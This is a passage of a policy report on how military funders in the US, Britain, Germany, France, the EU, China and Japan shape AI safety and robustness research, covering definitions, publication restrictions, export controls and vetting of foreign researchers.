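Turek made the opposite case to CSIS, arguing that the military needs stricter evidence than industry does. A company can choose where to use AI and start with low-stakes products, while an enemy may force the DoD to use it in life-or-death situations. He pointed out that users easily get around the safeguards on commercial language models, which would be unacceptable in a weapon or a combat vehicle. The DoD therefore needs more than the "helpful and harmless" alignment of chatbots, including mathematical guarantees about what a system will do.

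Assured Autonomy supports Turek's argument and is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West ask for. The 2026 strategy, published after their paper, supports the critics. In it, Hegseth accepted more risk from AI in order to move faster, which is much the same trade-off they had warned about. The stricter standard exists in DARPA's research programs, but officials who buy AI under the strategy have strong reasons not to wait for it. Stricter evidence would also not fully answer the critics' objection, since a system can provably do what its operators want and still harm people whom the operators were willing to harm.

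### Do academics adopt the funder's definition?

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, is the clearest case of adoption. It acknowledges a DARPA contract that Hu and colleagues and Adams and colleagues also list. It expanded the triage dataset to 200 examples and kept the high and low targets.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, chose correctly 88% of the time when told to aim for high levels of the attributes, but only 22% of the time when told to aim for low levels. Chen and colleagues call this gap "bias" and treat it as a flaw. Their method, which has the model list and weigh the relevant facts before choosing, raised accuracy to 90.5% for high levels and 68% for low levels.

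The gap is an error if the goal is to match any decision-maker, but some of it may be desirable if the goal is good values, because most people would want a model to be reluctant to favor high-status patients. In their definition of low fairness, Chen and colleagues write that it fits the "broader strategic and moral objectives of the military medical system". Yet they introduce the method as a tool for healthcare and finance, so a reader of the opening pages might not realize that the idea of alignment behind it came from a military program.

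Adams and colleagues also count models' preference for "high" moral targets as a bias, but they present their work as "pluralistic alignment", a term that these DARPA contractors borrowed from academics for systems that can reflect different people's values. Hu and colleagues likewise say that the research closest to their own is earlier work on making language models answer like particular groups of people.

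Other papers with military funding show no sign of the triage program's definition. *GenARM* (2024) acknowledges support from DARPA, ONR and AFOSR alongside NSF and three companies, and one of its DARPA grants came from GARD. It presents a way to steer a language model toward people's preferences as it generates text, a standard aim in chatbot research. The Army-funded *Value Alignment Verification* appeared in 2020, two years before DARPA announced In the Moment, so it can't have taken its definition from that program.

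These few papers suggest that academics adopt a funder's definition when they use its dataset and scoring method, not because of the funding alone. Kitware counts 60 publications from In the Moment by its own staff and university partners. A much better test would be to check how many of them score a model's reluctance to be unfair as an error.

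## What may be published, and who may take part?

A 1985 White House policy lets academics at US universities publish most of the research they do for the DoD. The policy protects only "fundamental research", and officials decide whether a project qualifies. A single contract clause or restricted file can change whether it qualifies, and therefore who may work in the laboratory.

### Directive 189

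In the early 1980s, many scientists feared that the US government's efforts to keep sensitive technology from potential adversaries would restrict ordinary science. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The definition excludes product development and research that companies keep to themselves.

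Whether research counts as fundamental depends on whether its results are normally published and shared, not on its subject or funder. Research on fooling a drone's camera can therefore qualify, while a soil study may not if a company plans to keep the results secret.

The White House (1985) announced a directive promising that the products of fundamental research would stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, agencies were supposed to classify the work, so research would be either open or secret. But the directive also allowed any restrictions that other laws imposed. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described academics' relief at the directive but argued that it contained a loophole.

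Universities have had to keep asking for the policy to be reaffirmed. COGR, an association of research universities, gave reaffirmation as the goal in its 2001 handout *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research*. The DoD later sent its departments a memo on the subject, which the AAU, another university association, posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The need to repeat the policy suggests that some contracting offices had not been following it.

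### How a project loses its protection

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students want to stop printed patterns from fooling a drone's camera. One student is a US citizen, and the other is an Indian citizen on a student visa. If the team has an ordinary research grant and uses public photographs, both students can take part, and the team can publish its paper, code and patterns.

DARPA has "sole discretion" to decide what counts as fundamental research. If DARPA wants to fund a proposal that doesn't qualify, the university can change the project or accept the restrictions.

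If a company holds the main contract and the university is its subcontractor, the contract may include a clause from the DoD's purchasing rules, DFARS's *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016). The clause bars the university team from releasing any unclassified information about the project without written approval, unless the information is already public. The team must request approval through the company at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the DoD's answer, so approval may not arrive in time for a conference deadline.

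The clause has an exception for fundamental research. The Department of Defense (2013) revised the clause to address such research, two years after proposing the change. The exception applies only if a contracting officer determines in writing that the university's work is fundamental. A professor who assumes that campus research is automatically exempt could break the contract by giving a talk about the work.

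The team might then ask for the specifications of a real military camera, which the DoD marks as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The exception applies only if the project involves no CUI, so the team could lose it over one file, even for experiments on public photographs. The team might avoid this by leaving the file with the company, since DARPA allows a subcontractor's part of a project to count as fundamental research when the rest does not.

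Under DARPA's model agreement, *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, a research team that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) must protect it to a federal cybersecurity standard and report any breach within 72 hours. The team also needs DARPA's approval to publish. The agreement exempts papers written for academic requirements, but only if they aren't meant for release outside the institution. That would cover a course paper but not a dissertation that the university publishes.

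Export controls can affect the Indian student even if nothing leaves the country, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export. COGR explains that these controls exclude fundamental research at universities, so universities don't have to restrict who takes part. But if the team accepts limits on publication, it can lose the exclusion, and the student may then need a government license to work on the project, depending on the technology. General image-recognition software probably wouldn't require one, but technical data about a military drone might.

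Finally, suppose the team finds a pattern that reliably blinds a drone the Army already uses, and the DoD classifies the result. Anyone who works on it now needs a security clearance and a reason to know about it, and the work has to move to an approved facility. The Indian student has to leave the project. The US student can stay after getting a clearance, but can't put the result in a public dissertation.

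### What universities accept

Universities can refuse restricted work, and their rules differ a good deal. Carnegie Mellon University's *Restricted Research* (1988) bars such work from academic departments. The university counts research as restricted if it is classified or if publication must be delayed more than six months. A sponsor may ask for a delay of up to six months to protect inventions, and may take 30 days to remove its own confidential information from a paper.

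Carnegie Mellon's policy allows restricted research only in "semi-autonomous units", which it lists as the Mellon Institute and the Software Engineering Institute. Professors can work there as consultants or while on formal leave from their departments. They get no credit toward promotion for work that other scholars can't read. Students can occasionally take jobs in these units, but restricted work can't count toward a degree until it is released. The university also can't make such work a condition of admission or financial aid.

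These rules protect students well, but they don't clearly cover the most common restriction in the example, a requirement for DoD approval. The approval process has no fixed length. The DoD might answer in two weeks or refuse permission altogether, so it is hard to say in advance whether the delay will exceed six months. Carnegie Mellon University decides unclear cases individually, weighing the new knowledge a project might produce against its effect on the university's openness.

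Even with this separation, a professor can consult on a secret problem and then give students a version without the secret details. The students' work stays publishable, but the military still influences what they study, and the students may not know where the problem came from.

Other universities have different rules. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* bars classified work on the University of New Hampshire's campus, but lets staff consult privately if they don't use university facilities. Under its *Classified or Sensitive Research*, the University of Louisville usually declines publication limits but may accept them if, for instance, they affect only a small part of the results. The University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy* permits classified research but keeps it separate from other work. So the example project could continue at one university but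 have to stop at another.

### Open tools and restricted attacks

DARPA's robustness programs differ in openness as much as the universities do. GARD, which excluded military systems and data, was much easier to keep open, and its researchers released Armory and other tools for anyone to use.

All research in SABER, a program in which a red team attacks a self-driving vehicle and a drone, is restricted. DARPA explains in its solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, that fundamental research probably can't meet the program's goals, or that the results would be likely to reveal how military systems perform. The agency expects work at the unclassified, CUI (controlled unclassified information) and SECRET levels. Teams need DARPA's permission to publish any results, including unclassified ones.

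DARPA says teams can probably do "a good amount" of the research in unclassified settings between exercises, but anyone taking part in the exercises needs at least a SECRET clearance. The guide that lists what is classified is itself CUI, so the public can learn that DARPA restricts the program's findings but not exactly which findings are secret.

One bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research within SABER. DARPA's standard terms allow this, but DARPA replied that any publication would need review and approval because SABER as a whole is not fundamental research.

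AI Forge has nearly the opposite terms.

| Term | AI Forge | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Type of research | Fundamental | Not fundamental |
| Project leader | US citizen or permanent resident | US citizen with a security clearance |
| Student on a visa | Allowed, with approval | Not allowed |
| Permanent resident | Allowed, with approval | Allowed, but not in CUI or classified work |
| Software | Permissive open-source license preferred | Shared within the red team |

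AI Forge still restricts participation more than publication. According to GovSignals, every foreign participant, including a permanent resident, must submit two forms, including a justification form, and two identity documents, and must be approved before taking part in the pitch phase. A researcher on an H-1B visa can be the technical lead but not a principal investigator or co-investigator. Only principal investigators and co-investigators can present at Pitch Day, so a colleague would have to present the visa holder's idea.

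After these checks, DARPA encourages the team to release its software under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone in the world use and change the code, including in products whose own code is secret. The checks therefore can't do much to keep finished results from foreign governments. They might protect unpublished ideas or the companies' models that the teams use, or they might just be DARPA's usual procedure.

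In its June request for information, DARPA described AI Forge as fundamental research but asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) and classified research. It may have wanted to know which universities could continue a successful project if it became restricted, but the request alone doesn't show that DARPA plans to restrict AI Forge later. DARPA also asked which contract terms slow universities down, and gave publication restrictions as an example.

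### Checks on foreign ties

Directive 189 concerns research results. Since June 2023, the DoD has also required security reviews of the people proposed for fundamental research. DARPA applies these reviews to every proposal it selects for an award. Researchers list their positions, funding and other projects on forms, which DARPA checks for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Relevant ties include money from those countries, affiliations with organizations connected to their governments, and patents filed there on research funded by the US government.

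Most foreign ties don't lead to automatic refusal. DARPA first tries to agree with the university on a way to reduce the risk, such as having a professor give up a position abroad. Two rules allow few or no exceptions. Since October 2023, a university that hosts a Confucius Institute, a cultural institute funded by the Chinese government, has needed a waiver to receive DoD money. Since August 2024, the DoD has been unable to fund a project if one of the people under review belongs to a "malign" foreign talent recruitment program, or if the university has no policy on such programs.

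After the award, a university that learns of a problem has five business days to report it, and the DoD has 30 business days to respond. If the DoD doesn't respond, the university may assume there is no threat. A university can also challenge a rejection, but the office that issued the review policy mediates the challenge.

DARPA's list of relevant ties does not include coauthoring a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university. But DARPA compares the forms with public information, and a joint paper could reveal an affiliation or funding source that does count. A cautious professor might therefore end a harmless collaboration rather than risk losing an award. The number of joint papers would fall even if DARPA had never refused anyone for writing one.

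DARPA says it doesn't collect information on race, color or national origin or consider them in its assessment. The reviews will still affect people who have studied or worked in China more than others, since they are more likely to have ties there. Outsiders may also find it hard to see the delays, because DARPA doesn't include the security review when it counts how long an award takes.

### What the rules could change in practice

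These documents are good evidence of what the DoD permits, but they don't show how often it refuses a paper or a person, or how many researchers never apply. The effects on a laboratory could still be large. Suppose a professor has six doctoral students, four of them on visas. All six could work on an AI Forge project if DARPA approved the four on visas. Only the other two could work on SABER, and they would need clearances to attend the exercises. A professor who came to rely on programs like SABER would have a reason to recruit more US citizens, regardless of the other applicants' abilities.

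The rules could also affect which experiments academics attempt. The easiest way to keep a project open is to use public data and avoid real military systems, as GARD did. Bastian complained in 2025 that academics still neglected physical attacks and the larger systems around an AI model. This may be partly because realistic military equipment brings restrictions that professors and students can't accept and, if so, the DoD is discouraging some of the research it says is missing.

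Secrecy is easier to justify for a working attack than for a new defense. If researchers published a way to disable a military drone, an enemy could use it before the DoD fixed the weakness. But the same method might work on delivery drones or self-driving cars, whose makers can't fix a problem they don't know about. Reviewers could reduce this risk by letting researchers warn the manufacturers, or describe the weakness without instructions for exploiting it.

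Approval could also bias what other researchers know about safety. Suppose SABER's red team tried ten attacks and five worked. If DARPA approved papers on four of the failures but one of the successes, readers would see an 80% failure rate instead of 50%, and the vehicles would look safer than they are. Nothing public shows that DARPA selects papers this way, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it did.

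Companies restrict research too, and nothing like Directive 189 applies to work they pay for themselves. Google, OpenAI and DeepMind published their early work on adversarial examples and human feedback, but they could have kept it secret. An academic with a DARPA grant for fundamental research has a firmer right to publish than a company employee. An academic working on SABER needs permission to publish, as the employee does, and could also face penalties under secrecy or export laws.

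## How do European countries handle military funding of AI research?

European militaries fund a smaller share of public research than the DoD does. In 2024, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) accounted for £3.1 billion of the British government's £20.4 billion in net research and development spending, according to ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026). That is 15%, compared with about half in the US. Several European governments fund both civilian and military AI safety research, so researchers can compare the two within one country.

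### Britain's defense laboratory and its academics

The MOD's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), had an income of £971 million in the year to March 2025. Dstl (2025) reports that outside partners carried out £336 million of its research that year, down 27% from £461 million the year before, mainly because the MOD was short of money.

Little of the UK Ministry of Defence's (MOD) research money seems to reach universities. The MOD spent over £600 million on research contracts and grants in 2023–24, and universities received between 1% and 5% in most categories, according to UK Defence Journal. If that range held across all categories, universities would have received roughly £6–30 million. The MOD admits that its systems can't track research contracts precisely, and the figure may leave out universities that work as subcontractors to companies.

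Dstl also shares costs with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian funder. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes AiTASHA, a two-year, £1.25 million project funded this way. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and four universities are building AI to help intelligence analysts who have more data than they can read. The system will recommend which data a person should review first and what new data would be most useful to collect. It has to be explainable so that analysts can defend their conclusions, and the team will also study human factors and ethics.

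AiTASHA came out of a "sandpit", a week in which about 60 academics, government scientists and defense officials worked out project ideas together. Two projects won funding. The academics had more say over the research questions than they would have had in responding to a finished call for proposals, but they developed their ideas alongside the people whose problems they were supposed to solve. That may be why AiTASHA is meant to produce explanations that help an analyst defend a conclusion, which won't necessarily help someone the system has wrongly flagged.

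### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Defense was a large part of its work well before ministers intervened. In 2022, it opened a defense AI research center with Dstl, using money from the MOD's chief scientific adviser (Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence*). Its defense program has also studied robustness, and the institute's *Call for proposals* invited academics and companies to help write a report on the vulnerabilities of machine learning models in defense and start a toolbox of ways to protect them.

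The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) lists total income of £49.0 million. The subsidiary that receives the institute's defense and security partnership income brought in £14.4 million, or 29% of that total. EPSRC's core grant was £17.8 million.

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair asking for defense, national security and "sovereign" AI to be at the center of its work. He wrote that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). He also suggested replacing the leadership team (BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*). The institute agreed to do more defense work, but said it would continue its work on environment and health where this served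 the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders (Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*).

The institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects after reviewing over 100. According to its annual report, it reviewed the projects because EPSRC had made a narrower focus a condition of funding after an independent review in 2023. Computer Weekly blames Kyle's letter for the 78 decisions, but the report places them in the financial year that ended in March 2025, four months before he wrote it. The letter could still have affected what the institute did with the money and staff that the closures freed up.

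The institute kept some civilian research after both the closures and the letter, including work on weather forecasting and digital models of patients' hearts. Research on digital society fared less well and became a "function" that responds to demand from government and others. After the chief executive resigned, Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that some employees wanted a complete change of leadership.

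Pressure on the Alan Turing Institute increased in 2026, when UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, published a midterm review that found the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They also wanted the institute to bring back outside scientific advice. By July, the institute was hiring for another new defense AI center. A review in November found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026)).

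All of this pressure came from a civilian minister and a civilian funder, whose influence came from EPSRC's core grant of £100 million over five years. Counting military grants in the institute's papers would therefore miss the most important change in its direction. The case also suggests that civilian funding protects a civilian research agenda only as long as the government wants one.

### Dependable AI under JSP 936

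The UK Ministry of Defence set out its standards in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Dependability means how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The ministry takes its definition of "safe" from an older engineering standard: "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm".

JSP 936 distinguishes three properties that the word "robust" often covers. A reliable system does what its designers intended, to an acceptable standard. A robust system responds appropriately to inputs it wasn't designed for. A secure system withstands adversaries, accidental data loss and problems caused by connected systems. DARPA's definition of adversarial robustness in AI Forge covers only deliberate attacks, so a study of how well a drone's camera works in unexpected fog would fit the British definition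 of robustness better.

The directive is also more explicit than the DoD's five principles about who might be harmed. MOD staff must identify everyone a system affects, including civilians and "targets of military action", and assess the effects on each group. But the ministry distinguishes harm from a weapon's intended military effect, which leaves a gap much like the one in the DoD's principle on unintended behavior. Staff must still show that the benefits of using AI outweigh the wider damage, but the MOD itself judges whether they do.

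The MOD accepts that nobody may be able to explain a particular decision by a neural network. It relies more on testing because it considers a system's overall performance and risk most important. This could make the MOD more interested in funding research that predicts failures than research on a model's inner workings, although AiTASHA shows that it wants explanations too.

JSP 936 applies to MOD staff, including those who provide or commission research at any stage, so professors encounter it mainly through Dstl. Staff have to assess a project's ethical risks at the start and refer the most serious ones to a top civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the necessary tools don't exist yet. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying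 it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that several factors limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them, so the market may not provide the missing tools soon.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's main civilian funder of AI safety research is the AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department. It tests advanced models and gives grants to outside researchers. In one round, it gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect the social systems and critical infrastructure where people are starting to use AI (Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*). The round cost at most £4 million, and AiTASHA received more than six times the maximum grant.

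In July 2025, the institute and several partners also announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment and AI control. This research covers the possibility that a capable system might work against its operators, which AiTASHA doesn't cover. The October 2026 budget added £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but most of that may pay for the institute's own testing and research.

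The Turing Institute's defense program and the AI Security Institute's grants both deal with critical infrastructure. One Turing project, Smoke and Mirrors, uses AI to help defend against attackers. It creates a convincing imitation of an industrial control system, such as a power grid's, to trick malicious software into revealing what it does. The AI Security Institute's grants cover cases where AI itself is the source of the danger, for instance if a hospital or bank comes to depend on a system that fails.

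The UK's civilian AI agenda has also moved toward security, without defense ministry funding driving the change. In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers stressed crime, cyberattacks and weapons over bias.

### What European researchers may publish

Neither Britain nor the EU has an equivalent of Directive 189, the US policy that keeps most defense-funded fundamental research open. Funders' rules and contracts mostly determine what researchers can publish. EPSRC's parent body, UKRI, requires free public access to the research articles it funds, but a project that uses sensitive defense data may be unable to release some results. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence promises as much openness about ethics as security allows, which is weaker than a right to publish.

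European export rules also exempt less research than US rules do. The US exemption can cover applied research, but the EU and British exemption covers only "basic scientific research", meaning work that isn't mainly directed at a practical goal. A professor who wants to make a particular drone's camera harder to fool has a practical goal, and would probably have to rely on a separate exemption for information already in the public domain, or on the fact that much ordinary machine learning research isn't controlled.

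Britain also vets individuals, requiring students and researchers from many countries to get a government certificate before they work on certain sensitive technologies, whoever funds the research.

### Germany's civil clauses

Many German universities restrict their own military research through civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986, and roughly 70 universities now have one. Some clauses rule out military projects, while others only state a general commitment to peace.

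Civil clauses are hard to apply to AI safety because the same research can serve civilian and military purposes. A method that helps an image classifier withstand tampering could be used in a delivery van or a missile. A university might refuse to develop it for the armed forces but accept the same project from a civilian ministry. Once the team published its method, the armed forces could use it anyway. The clause would still affect who set the requirements and whether the team depended on the military for its next grant.

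Both sides of the dispute over civil clauses invoke the German constitution's protection of freedom of research. Opponents argue that a university shouldn't stop a professor from working with the armed forces, while supporters argue that universities should be free to set their own principles.

Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024 as part of a law to support the armed forces. Under the law, universities should cooperate with the military, and the state can require a university to do so if this is necessary for national security. The ban had little immediate effect, since no Bavarian university was known to have a civil clause, but it prevents students and professors from winning one later. In 2025, a teachers' union, peace groups and other plaintiffs challenged the law before Bavaria's constitutional court.

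The defense and interior ministries jointly oversee the Cyberagentur, a federal agency founded in 2020 to fund high-risk cybersecurity research, so a university with a civil clause has to decide whether the agency's money counts as military. Like DARPA, the agency often has several teams compete in phases and drops some along the way. One of its programs, HEGEMON, aims to develop tests for generative AI models before security agencies rely on them, because standard tests may not show whether a general-purpose model is good enough for a specialized government task. In this setting, a trustworthy model is one that performs an agency's task dependably.

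### France's defense agencies

France has no comparable tradition of civil clauses, and its defense ministry works closely with civilian research bodies. The Defense Innovation Agency (AID), created in 2018, pays for doctoral students and funds projects jointly with the National Research Agency (ANR), the main civilian funder. In 2024 the ministry also set up an AI agency, AMIAD, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. AMIAD mainly builds AI for the armed forces, so AID matters more to most university laboratories, though AMIAD has a site beside the École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris that the defense ministry oversees.

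AID and ANR jointly funded SAIDA, a research chair on the security of AI for defense, which began in 2020. Teddy Furon led it in Rennes at Inria, the national computer science institute. The team studied attackers who corrupt training data, steal a model, extract private information from it, or fool it with altered inputs. It took reliability to mean performing well under uncertainty and security to mean resisting attack.

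SAIDA and DARPA's GARD program both dealt with attacks on machine learning, but only SAIDA included the theft of private training data. Leaving it out of GARD was therefore DARPA's choice, and other defense funders needn't do the same. SAIDA also produced ordinary public papers, despite having "defense" in its name.

In France, restrictions on who can do research are more visible than restrictions on what can be published. Doctorates funded by the defence innovation agency (AID) are commonly advertised as open only to citizens of the EU, Britain or Switzerland. Some laboratories are also "restricted zones", where newcomers need official approval even if the military doesn't fund their work.

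In its 2019 AI strategy, the French defense ministry made trustworthy AI depend on respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of commanders. These rules mostly cover how the armed forces use AI, and they leave academics to define robustness in technical terms.

### Separate budgets in the EU

The EU separates civilian and military research funding most clearly. Horizon Europe, its main research program for 2021 to 2027, must focus exclusively on civilian applications. The European Defence Fund supports military research and development, with about €1 billion available in its 2025 calls. Roughly a third of the fund's overall budget is for research, and universities usually take part in international teams with companies.

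Both programs have paid for work on robust AI. The Defence Fund supports FaRADAI (Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence). "Frugal" means a system can learn from little data, which matters to armed forces because they may have few pictures of an enemy's new vehicle. Horizon Europe funded ELSA, a network on secure and safe AI that focused on robustness, privacy and human oversight. CISPA, a German research center, led the network. The Turing Institute took part, and its annual report lists £74,687 in ELSA funding for 2024–25.

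The EU's civilian and military research programmes differ more in their funding terms than in the technical problems they address. Horizon Europe requires open access to the scientific articles it funds. The European Defence Fund has no such general requirement, and participating countries can classify results. The fund can't support lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control, apart from certain defensive systems. The EU's AI Act, which protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. A classifier used at border crossings could therefore have to meet the Act's requirements, while a similar one used only on the battlefield would not.

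The European Commission has been trying to relax the civilian-only rule. It published options for supporting dual-use research in January 2024, and in July 2025 it proposed opening Horizon Europe's successor, which would start in 2028, to dual-use projects. Supporters argue that the current rule makes Europe pay twice for similar technology. Researchers who prefer the rule worry about secrecy, limits on foreign partners and a gradual change in what the program rewards. The AI research might change little at first, since civilian and military funders already support work on robustness.

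### Do separate funders produce different safety research?

Some entries in the last column are inferences from what each funder pays for.

| Funder | Safety problem | Publication | What "safe" mainly means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: MOD and Dstl | Explainable support for analysts; vulnerable models | Depends on the contract and data | No unacceptable harm, apart from intended military effects |
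| Britain: AI Security Institute | Failures in society and infrastructure; alignment and control | Usually open | Advanced AI doesn't cause serious harm |
| Germany: Cyberagentur | Tests of generative models | Depends on the contract | The model performs an agency's task dependably |
| France: AID with ANR | Attacks on data and models | Open papers from SAIDA | The system is reliable and resists attack |
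| EU: European Defence Fund | Robustness with little data | No general open-access rule | The system works in military conditions under human control |
| EU: Horizon Europe | Robustness, privacy and human oversight | Open access to articles | The system is robust and respects people's rights |

Civilian and military funders are separate, but they support some of the same technical research, including work on robustness and privacy. The clearest difference in subject is in Britain, where the civilian institute funds research on AI that might escape its operators' control. However, DARPA, the US military research agency, also includes this danger in AI Forge.

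The projects differ more in whom the research is supposed to protect. The military projects start with an analyst, a commander or a security agency that needs a system to work, while the civilian programs more often start with the public. This is consistent with funders influencing the purpose of safety research more than its methods, but a handful of projects can't establish that, partly because the funders also chose different researchers.

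## How do China, Japan, South Korea and Australia handle it?

China publishes much less about its defense research than European governments, which release the names and budgets of many projects. Outsiders therefore have to piece together the Chinese military's part in university AI research from contract notices, grant numbers and official rules. Japan has the most useful records of the four countries, because its defense ministry reports every year how many academics applied for its funding.

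### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of linking the civilian and defense sectors so that the armed forces can draw on the whole economy's technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defense policy. Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

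Seven Chinese universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, have especially close ties to the military. They include Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, while the education ministry oversees most other leading universities.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024, and studied the organizations that won at least two. Universities and research institutes in this group won 423 contracts. The Seven Sons won 114 of those, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization, won 92. Other institutions won the remaining half or so, and some of them had no well-documented links to the defense sector. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian university, won 14 public contracts in the two years,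 according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network connecting sensors to weapons.

That is more civilian involvement than *The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion* (Fritz, 2021) might have led readers to expect, since it described the strategy as still at an early stage. But the notices don't show whether the policy caused this involvement, and they record purchases, not research grants. Among the contracts with a published value, research institutions received an average of about $161,000. Harbin Engineering University, for example, won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones could reassign its tasks.

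Some of the contracts may have paid for safety-related work, because McFaul and colleagues included testing and evaluation technology. But they didn't count that technology separately, and their data contains no secret contracts. The notices are good evidence that Chinese academics do applied military AI work, but they can't show how much the military spends on making AI safe.

### What Chinese acknowledgements can reveal

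Chinese researchers usually list grant numbers in their papers, which can help identify military funding. The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the main civilian funder of basic research. A grant number beginning with "JCKY" usually belongs to a national defense research program, even if the paper doesn't describe the grant.

An author's employer can matter as much as the grant. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the armed forces, but its researchers also receive civilian foundation grants. If they acknowledge only the civilian foundation, a search for military funders will miss a paper by military employees. Deep TAMER raised the same problem because most of its authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory.

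Counting every paper from a defense-linked university would overcount defense-funded work. Beihang researchers, for example, have published openly on printed patches that fool image classifiers. A civilian grant may have funded a given paper on these patches, even if the laboratory also does military work.

Suppose that in a set of 100 Chinese papers on robustness, 10 list a defense grant. Another 45 list only civilian grants, but 15 of those have authors at the military's own university and 30 come from the Seven Sons. The military share is 10% if only grants count, 25% if employers count too, and 55% if university ties also count. No published count of Chinese papers on robustness or trustworthy AI seems to separate these cases.

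Acknowledgements also tend to underreport military funding. Researchers can't name a secret program in a public paper, and they may prefer not to name a military one because US rules limit joint work with institutions tied to China's military. A defense grant listed in a paper is therefore fairly strong evidence of military support, but a list of only civilian funders is weak evidence that there was none.

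### Safety and secrecy in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and China's civilian standards cover both. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, describes a national standards group on AI safety. The group's chair directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry. The national standards committee's priorities for 2026 include AI agents, safeguards on models, data security and chatbots that imitate people.

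In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The ministry, which also oversees the Seven Sons defense universities, now supervises the ethics review of AI research. It's unclear how much a committee at one of those universities could do about a secret military project.

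China's main public standard for military AI is human control. In a 2021 position paper for UN talks on weapons, the Chinese government called for people to keep control of weapons that use AI. That standard leaves open what a researcher would have to demonstrate before calling such a system safe.

China has no public equivalent of Directive 189, the US policy on open research. Its secrecy law applies regardless of who funds the research, and universities commonly check papers for state secrets before publication. Researchers there still publish plenty of work on robustness in international journals and conferences, but outsiders can't tell what the checks removed.

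### The norm against military research in Japan

Japanese scientists rejected military research for decades on professional principle. In 1950, the newly founded Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, pledged that they would never take part in research for war. The pledge expressed remorse for scientists' help with Japan's war effort. The council repeated it in 1967, after the public learned that the US military had given money to the Physical Society of Japan, according to The Japan Times (2017).

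In 2015, the defense ministry opened a program that pays universities, public institutes and companies for basic research with possible defense uses. The council replied in 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which upheld both earlier pledges but did not forbid anyone to apply. According to Univ Journal, the council wanted universities to review such projects on technical and ethical grounds, and academic societies to write guidelines for their fields.

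A statement with no legal force could still stop a professor from applying, because applicants need their employer's consent. Shinshu University, for example, barred applications until November 2025.

The table below shows how many researchers applied. The figures up to 2025 come from 防衛装備庁's *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), an applicant guide from ATLA, the defense ministry's procurement agency. The 2026 applications and awards come from 信濃毎日新聞's *〈社説〉大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), a regional newspaper editorial that opposes the program.

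| Fiscal year | Budget | University applications | Other applications | University awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | ¥0.3 billion | 58 | 51 | 4 |
| 2016 | ¥0.6 billion | 23 | 21 | 5 |
| 2017 | ¥11.0 billion | 22 | 82 | 0 |
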